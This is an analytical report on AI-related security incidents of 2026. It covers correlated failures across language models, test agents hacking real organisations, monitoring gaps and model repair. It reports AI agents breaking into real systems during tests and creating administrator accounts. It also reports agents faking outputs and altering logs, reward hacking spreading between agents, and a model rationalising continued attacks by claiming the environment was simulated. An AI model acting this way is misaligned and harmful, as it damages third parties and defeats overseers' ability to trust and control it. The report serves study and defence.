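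Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters could not tell someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and run it on its own computers. A firm that discovers this problem during its first AI-run break-in loses time, so Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model in advance.

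Faster analysis shortens only one part of the response. Hugging Face reconstructed its attack quickly, but only after a weekend in which nobody had connected its tools' warnings. Many security teams are probably in a worse position. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, a company that sells security software, in which two-thirds of security teams spent a full day each week combining data from separate tools. Elastic also found that attackers used stolen passwords and keys an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If that is typical, a manager who takes ten minutes to answer the phone is too late to prevent this.

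The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI still wants a person to approve payments. This distinction is sensible because a company can reconnect an isolated server within minutes but may never recover money sent to a thief. CISA is more cautious. It asks organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and tested beforehand, so staff don't have to wait for permission, but containment still can't start until a person acts.

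The drawback of automatic containment is that it also acts on false alarms. Suppose that isolating a server costs a company £2,000 in lost work and that leaving a real intruder alone for another hour costs £100,000. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 50 is genuine. Isolating a hospital system that patients depend on could do far more harm, so it might not be worthwhile at the same rate of genuine alerts. An attacker might also set off the alarms on purpose to make a company shut itself down.

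Opinions differ on how much of the defence AI could take over. Futurescot reports that the NCSC envisions some agents looking for weaknesses in their own organisation's systems while others detect and contain break-ins at machine speed. However, David Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, has said that ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on, and he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The FBI's cyber strategy is more modest, with plans quoted by CyberScoop to use AI for jobs such as sorting large datasets and deciding which victims to notify first.

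Buying software won't fix every shortage. Legal 500's article warns that outside incident responders may be unavailable during a surge in attacks, because everyone needs them in the same week. An organisation that counts on hiring help within an hour could end up on a waiting list.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

AI also helps defenders find weaknesses to repair. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent despite the increase.

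Even if the share of flaws that attackers use stays at 1.4 per cent, the doubled total means they would use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Defenders do not know in advance which flaws attackers will use, so they have to consider far more of them. The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the last few months.

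Defenders are not fixing flaws fast enough to keep up with attackers. Jones, in *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk*, cites a 2026 report by Verizon, the telecoms company, which found that organisations had fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used, down from 38 per cent the year before. Jones works for a firm that sells security software, but the figures are Verizon's. Verizon also found that the exploitation of flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into an organisation, for the first time in 19 years.

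Software makers themselves have a backlog of flaws to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to help them secure their software. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, though the list may omit some repairs. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, need time to check each report, and AI can produce new reports much faster than they can deal with them.

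Large companies can fix flaws quickly when they have to. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Its customers then have to install the fixes, and hurried updates break things. Johnson writes that widespread patching appears to be part of the cause of recent outages in the US, and TechRadar links rushed updates to disruption at banks and in air traffic control. Companies can reduce this risk by testing updates before installing them, but the flaws stay open while they do.

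Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it so dangerous. The comparison is partly apt, because even the fastest attacker can't use a flaw that has been fixed everywhere. But it holds only if owners fix flaws faster than AI finds new ones, and according to Verizon's figures, owners are getting slower.

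## How can one fault harm many organisations at once, and how large can the harm get?

An unfixed flaw does the most damage when thousands of organisations have it at the same time. So far, this report has used scale to mean the number of AI instances working in parallel, but it can also mean the number of organisations that depend on the same model, supplier or tool. Parallel instances increase the number of actions, as when an attacker points 700 agents at a single company. When many organisations share a dependency, one action can do more harm. For example, one faulty file from a software supplier can stop thousands of companies, even with no agent involved.

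### Ten failures a year, or a thousand at once

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, about ten organisations fail in a typical year. More than 25 should fail in only about one year in 64,000. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely on one supplier and fail only when it does, which engineers call common-cause failure. The average is still ten a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none fail, and in the remaining year all 1,000 do.

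Real organisations are somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, each one has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing along with all the others.

| Source of the risk | Average failures a year | Typical year | Chance of more than 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 7 to 13 | about 1 in 64,000 |
| One-tenth shared | about 10 | 6 to 12 | about 1 in 1,000 |
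| All shared | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

Past experience is a poor guide to risk in the mixed case, because its ordinary years look just like years in which all failures are independent. There is a 99 per cent chance that ten years of records will show no trace of the shared cause. Even when all the risk is shared, there is a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a failure, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the supplier is safe.

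A thousand failures in one week are also worse than a thousand spread over a century. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the next town and hire specialists to rebuild its systems. If every hospital in the region loses its computers at the same time, the next town can't take the patients, and hospitals have to wait for specialists.

### From Windows to hiring software

A farmer who plants a single variety of crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists for a trade association, applied this idea to computers. Microsoft's Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so most computers had the same weaknesses. One of the report's examples was the Slammer worm of January 2003, which needed little information about its targets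 because they were nearly all alike.

Geer and colleagues draw a useful distinction between redundancy and diversity. A spare server protects a company against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that works on every server of that type, because the attack stops the spare too. They therefore wanted organisations to use more than one kind of system, and governments to treat competition policy as partly a matter of security.

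The trade association had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, so readers had reason to be wary of the report, though the association wrote in its introduction that the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. The report started a public argument about whether software monocultures exist, which Geer continued in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003).

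Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If they use separate recruiters, the second firm has its own list, which may put a strong candidate at the top whom the first firm overlooked.

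Under two fairly natural conditions, they prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a better algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on this loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. That is less reassuring for security, because attackers search for shared mistakes to exploit and nobody in a hiring market does.

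### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using one model to write code and another to check it gives an organisation less protection if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss one flaw in ten will both miss only one in 100 if their errors are independent. But if the second checker misses half of the flaws the first one misses, five in 100 will get past both.

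Measurements suggest that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. On a larger set, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This matters because organisations will presumably prefer more accurate models.

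Polling many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one was right.

Many copies of one model are less independent still. The experiments in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents on the same model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *N* is

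*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation),

which for ten agents gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. For 1,000 agents it gives less than 1.5. A thousand instances can do a thousand times the work of one, but they provide hardly more than one opinion on whether the work is right.

The newest broad measurement comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, who looked for a way to tell in advance which models will fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, or 190,000 texts. They then compared the models with a compression program, which shortens text by finding patterns in it. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can squeeze them into less space together than separately. The distance between two texts is

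(compressed size of both joined − smaller single size) ÷ larger single size.

Two texts that each compress to 100 kilobytes, and to 150 when joined, are at a distance of 0.5. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies to subtract the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

They also gave the 38 models ten standard tests, five times each, and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They scored each pair from 0 (no more agreement than expected by chance) to 1 (the most possible). The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, and the most different averaged about half that, at 0.086. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

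Tieman and Markou found that more dissimilar models tended to share fewer wrong answers. This held on all ten tests after they allowed for the models' ability, but the link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected, so a careful buyer might reduce the overlap by choosing dissimilar models but could not remove it. The study leaves open whether a system built from dissimilar models fails less often, and it tested models answering questions, not agents using tools.

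The result also depends on what counts as chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such measurement depends on which baseline for independence, models and questions are chosen. Tieman and Markou estimated their baseline from the other 36 models, so a mistake that all 38 make, the kind an attacker would most like to find, would largely be counted as chance.

Different brand names are weak evidence that two AI models will make errors independently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that swapping in a checker from another model family did not reduce the overlap in errors. It tested only a few combinations of models, but its result agrees with the larger studies.

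There is also some direct evidence about security. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for routine office scripts. Every script had exploitable weaknesses, and 9 of the 17 types found appeared in code from all three tools. The tools were probably not fully independent, because Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Another AI tool reviewed the scripts and may have missed some weaknesses.

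Flaws can also multiply within one company. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. When asked to explain their choices, the agents pointed to code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 per cent of cases and recognised the weakness in 69.9 per cent. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it.

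### Four AI developers and one testing firm

The clearest common-cause failure among the AI incidents of 2026 happened at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during the same tests in May.

OpenAI (2026) said of its own case on 4 August that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment gave it to them. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a slightly different explanation from an unnamed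 source, who said that the internet access was there for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On either account, several developers depended on the same arrangements.

The developers also depended on the same detection. Irregular notified them in late July, about two months or more after the break-ins. Anthropic went public on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed within about a week, and Google confirmed its part only on 18 September. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, one of which shared its name with a fictional target. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes a Google executive as saying that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google made sure the companies knew.

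Several breaches can share a root cause and still be separate incidents, as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He was objecting to Irregular's position that the breaches were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one test scenario. The distinction matters in practice because Irregular could repair the cause once, but each organisation whose systems a model had entered had to find out what the model had touched. Irregular's August findings gave no total number of cases, and the company had earlier declined to say whether other clients were affected (The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), so the four known developers are a minimum.

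Constantin concludes that the events were mainly a failure to manage a supplier, since four laboratories had not independently lost control of four models. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) similarly called the firm a single point of failure. The supplier's failure explains how the models reached the internet, but only partly why they then broke into systems. In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute had given models internet access on purpose. In tests that began on 25 July, it found 19 actions outside the permitted range, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another developer's model. It noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and found no harm. Two testing organisations with different set-ups had similar trouble within months, so the models' own behaviour must be part of the explanation.

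Few tests produce incidents like these. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing none.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fault can also pass from one system to the next without a common supplier, as Slammer did. Agents that read one another's work give faults a new way to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed, and instructions not to get around the test. The agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the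 wrong answer that the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case, 34 per cent still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent after three rounds.

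These experiments help show how much agents influence one another, which the July attack on Hugging Face left unclear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the July message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid decided which agents saw which work, and the influence was still large.

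The cheating harmed nobody, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem. The network experiments used a single model, so every agent had the same susceptibility. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread, by the same reasoning as Geer's, but Vaid did not test a mixed network.

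### What the largest shared failures have cost

The most expensive examples of shared failure did not involve AI. On 27 June 2017, hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread automatically through company networks worldwide and left computers unusable. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage, including about $870 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

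Maersk's experience illustrates the difference between redundancy and diversity. According to Greenberg, the company had about 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, and any one could replace another. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. That copy was no better protected than the rest, but it happened to be in a different state when the attack came.

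On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and some businesses took days to recover. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Losses were large despite the quick withdrawal because the update had already reached almost every customer it could reach.

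In *The Infinite Surface*, Yee-Sobraques (2026) identifies CrowdStrike's update mechanism as the outage's traceable entry point and argues that AI incidents no longer have an entry point that defenders can list in advance. The article's five examples do differ from one another, but the entry point in Irregular's tests was ordinary. It was a test environment with a misconfigured internet connection, which somebody could have checked.

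### How bad could an extreme event be?

Insurers and central banks have estimated the losses from hypothetical events larger than any so far. In 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and Cambridge researchers estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cause worldwide losses of $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three scenarios, which ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It is about 350 times the estimated loss from NotPetya, but less than 1 per cent of world output over five years.

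Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that an attack that stopped any one of the five most active US banks from making payments would affect 38 per cent of the banking network on average. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund estimated that extreme losses from cyber incidents at single companies had reached about $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 level.

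These numbers measure different things, and the largest is the least certain because no event near that size has happened. It depends heavily on assumptions about how long payments would stop and whether people could find another way to pay. The estimates also predate the AI attacks of 2026. Agents probably change the likelihood of such an event more than its maximum size, which depends mainly on how much of the economy relies on one system.

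### The harm in 2026, and what a catastrophe would need

The confirmed harm from the AI incidents of 2026 has been small. The July break-in left Hugging Face with a lot of repair work but did little harm to its customers. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's statement that the three companies suffered no harm. In August, The Record reported that Anthropic's model had taken credentials from a real company and reached a live database. That is more serious, but nothing suggests a loss comparable to those of 2017 or 2024.

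Criminals using AI have done more damage, such as the theft of about 67,000 people's data in South Korea. Mondaq, a legal news service, says a Spanish organisation reported that an AI agent changed personal data and gained access to its invoices, but the regulator has not verified this. Such break-ins are of an ordinary size for cybercrime. Some victims may not yet know they were attacked, so the confirmed total will probably grow.

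To cause a catastrophe, an intruder would have to want to do damage, or at least not avoid it. The July agents were mostly looking for clues about a test. The intruder would also have to reach something that many organisations rely on. The agents came fairly close, since companies download models and software from Hugging Face, but their one edit to Hugging Face's code never reached a release. The harm would then have to spread before anyone withdrew the faulty component, and recovery would have to be slow, for example because the attack had also destroyed the backups.

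NotPetya met all four of these conditions. The CrowdStrike outage was neither intentional nor destructive, yet it still cost billions. A hostile group that wants a catastrophe will try to bring the four conditions about together, so multiplying their small probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

### When sharing protects everyone

Dependence on one supplier also has a large benefit, because one repair can protect every customer. Irregular says it fixed the known problems in its environment, and those repairs covered all four developers. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, it protected every company the group was attacking through Claude. Few of the 1,000 organisations in the example could afford security staff as good as a large provider's.

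Suppose that 1,000 organisations move to a shared provider, which cuts each one's yearly risk of failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The average falls from ten failures a year to two, but all 1,000 organisations now fail together, about once every 500 years. Sharing is the better choice unless each failure does more than five times as much harm when all the others happen at the same time. That is probably not the case for clothes shops, but it might be for hospitals or payment systems, because their customers would have no alternative.

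A single fix also may not protect everyone. Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited protected only those who had installed it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Artex can work with models from several developers, so an attacker blocked by one provider may switch to another. Shared safeguards can also block defenders, as when the filters on commercial models stopped Hugging Face from analysing the attack against it.

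A supplier can keep most of the benefit by releasing changes in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But an urgent security fix would also reach everyone else an hour late. If an attack doubles every three hours, that delay means about 26 per cent more compromised systems, which is often worth accepting to avoid a worldwide outage, but an hour would be far too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

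## Why are incidents involving opaque systems harder to notice, explain and undo?

Releasing an update in stages helps only if somebody notices that the first machines have gone wrong. That would have been easy with CrowdStrike's update, since a crashed computer is hard to miss. But an AI agent that does harm usually keeps running, and most of its records look normal. Staff have to find out that something happened, why it happened and how to reverse it, and opacity can slow each step.

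### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) traces opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of expertise and the way the system itself works. A company may keep a system secret to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. Even when code is published, most people lack the skill to read it. The way a system works can make it opaque even to experts. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word in an email. Anyone with access can read the weights, but they don't explain a decision the way a person would. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and few of them mean anything on their own.

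Secrecy mostly delays people outside the company. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in because the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's private records, and companies disclose little about their internal tests. Lack of expertise delays the decision that follows an alert, because the person on duty can't judge what the warning means. The way the system works makes incidents slow to explain and repair, even for the company that built the model. A disclosure law might give a victim the attacker's name a few days sooner, but it can't make the model easier to understand.

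### What monitors miss

Many harmful actions look like ordinary ones in a log. When an intruder uses a stolen password, the log shows a successful login. If a clerk opens forty customer files in a morning, the record looks the same whether the customers phoned or the clerk is selling their addresses. The difference is whether the person had permission, which the log often leaves out. AI agents in a hacking test are even harder to judge, because their normal work includes running commands and trying things that fail.

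Failed attempts can reveal an intruder, but they can also hide the attempt that succeeds. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems. The company describes the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones", in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

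Signs of an AI incident can also be spread across a model's developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build products on it, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Modal's customer each held part of the July evidence, and none of them could see all of it.

Microsoft's automated monitors missed a larger share of incidents in its generative AI services than in its other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in the AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with the same number from the other services. Engineers or customers reported 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, as mentioned in the first section, but only 13.7 per cent of the others. The monitors on AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0 per cent of their reports, against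 3.8 per cent).

Part of this gap probably exists because the AI services are new. Almost half of them were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older products. For every 100 incidents that monitors caught, the AI services had about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 for the other services. More monitors would presumably close some of the gap.

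Some harm may last longer because monitors typically measure things such as failed requests, and a request that returns a bad answer still counts as successful. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of requests failed within an hour. Bad or wrongly filtered answers made up 14.5 per cent of the serious incidents that the researchers classified by hand, and it was often users who reported them.

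The study covers one company and ended before agents were common. Most of its incidents were slow services or failed deployments, not break-ins. Monitors may well miss a larger share of security incidents, because an agent with a valid password resembles the bad answer more than the failed request, but this is a guess.

More sensitive monitors tend to raise more false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's July search found about one serious incident in 47,000 test runs. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful run and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 47,000 runs, it would flag one harmful run and about 470 harmless ones. People checking the alarms would soon come to expect false ones, and might dismiss the real one just as quickly.

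That July search missed a set of test runs in which models had internet access. Anthropic identified them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and no more incidents were found, leaving the total at four, involving seven runs. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million records would have needed about 85 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude. However, a Claude model may share the blind spots of the models it is checking.

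### Finding out why

Long records also make incidents slower to explain. Each of the seven Anthropic runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. AI can read records of that length quickly, but a full list of an agent's commands is not enough to explain an incident. Sidhu and colleagues want logs to include changes in the agent's task and permissions, who approved the set-up, and who was supposed to hear about problems. Without this information, an investigator can see that an agent opened a database but not whether anybody had allowed it. They add that current memory systems for agents may not support this kind of tracing, and that logging what users type raises privacy concerns.

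Programmers normally explain a bug by reproducing it. That is harder with a language model because its behaviour is partly random. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the recorded incidents to see what they would do. One internal model had stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the re-runs it continued. It had apparently stopped by luck the first time, and nobody could have known that from the original record.

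Investigators need to re-run a model many times to judge reliably how it behaves. A model that does something harmful in 30 per cent of runs has about a one in six chance of not doing it in any of five runs.

The records themselves may be false. For example, agents left small faked outputs in about 7 per cent of the July records. Wijk and colleagues report that agents also altered some logs they could reach, but the researchers saw no successful change to the originals they were working from. The July evidence is therefore probably sound, largely because the originals were stored where the agents couldn't edit them.

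A model's written reasoning is less trustworthy than a log of its actions. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. When the investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate instances of the model, those instances were much more likely to recognise a real system. In re-runs, clearer evidence changed the model's behaviour little until it was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whichever way justifies carrying on.

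The same reasoning misled a new type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, so developers should not rely only on reading a model's reasoning.

Anthropic also searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. In an experiment described in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible, and the model became more willing to escape test environments and attack infrastructure. Faulty exercises can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic did not conclude that they caused the real incidents.

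### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. If it were reliable, investigators would not need to trust what a model writes about itself. For years, leading research teams hoped to explain whole models part by part. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a lay account of what followed. Researchers first looked for single artificial neurons that stood for single ideas, and found that models don't work that way. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. But different teams then mapped the same model differently, and practical uses of the maps, such as lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods.

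The large interpretability teams have since lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

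One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

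The Mythos 5 investigation is a fair example of how useful they are at present. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. This evidence agreed with the re-runs but would not have settled much by itself.

### Repairing a model

A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change it, test it and release the new version. A model's harmful tendencies come instead from weights that also affect its other behavior. Nobody can yet identify those weights reliably, so developers combine several partial remedies.

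| Remedy | What it achieves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Makes the behaviour rarer in later versions | Some of the tendency, and every copy of the old version |
| Filters | Block requests or actions that look harmful | The tendency itself, wherever the filters are off |
| Withdrawal | Stops every copy the developer can find | Copies that others hold or the developer has overlooked |
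| Revoking credentials | Shuts an intruder out of known accounts | Stolen data, and any access that nobody has found |

Retraining seems to have helped at Anthropic. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the harmful action only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. It is also hard to prove that a model has been fixed. The model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed exercises still looked largely normal on broad safety tests.

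Filters work much faster. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But developers often turn filters off for hacking tests, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during such tests.

OpenAI took longer than one might expect to withdraw a model that only a small number of its employees had ever used. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, the day after its alert. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down and its weights locked away. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been in light use.

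Revoking credentials may not end an incident if agents can create new ones. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. Agents had also obtained the means to create new administrator credentials, so the company had to rebuild the affected systems. Even a complete rebuild can't restore confidentiality. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset would not remove any copies other people had already made.

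AI services were slow to repair even before agents became common. In the Microsoft study, AI incidents took 72 per cent longer on average to bring under control than incidents in other services, whichever type of remedy engineers used. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the serious AI incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent of them by changing code. Under pressure, they often preferred quicker measures such as returning to an earlier version. That may not help when a model misbehaves, because older models may misbehave too. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, the oldest being an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

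### Are such accidents inevitable?

In 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always produce accidents like this, however well people run them.

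These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody planned for or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, with little chance to pause. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a professor leaves, the others can keep teaching while the university looks for a replacement.

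Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to work out what is wrong, but in a tightly coupled system they have no time for that and need to follow drilled instructions from the centre. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) makes a similar point about automation, citing the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, and restrict others.

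Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. The leaders of these high-reliability organisations put safety first, paid for spare staff and equipment, treated small errors as warnings, and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This answers Perrow's point about opposite kinds of management, since an organisation can follow strict routines and still let anyone interrupt them.

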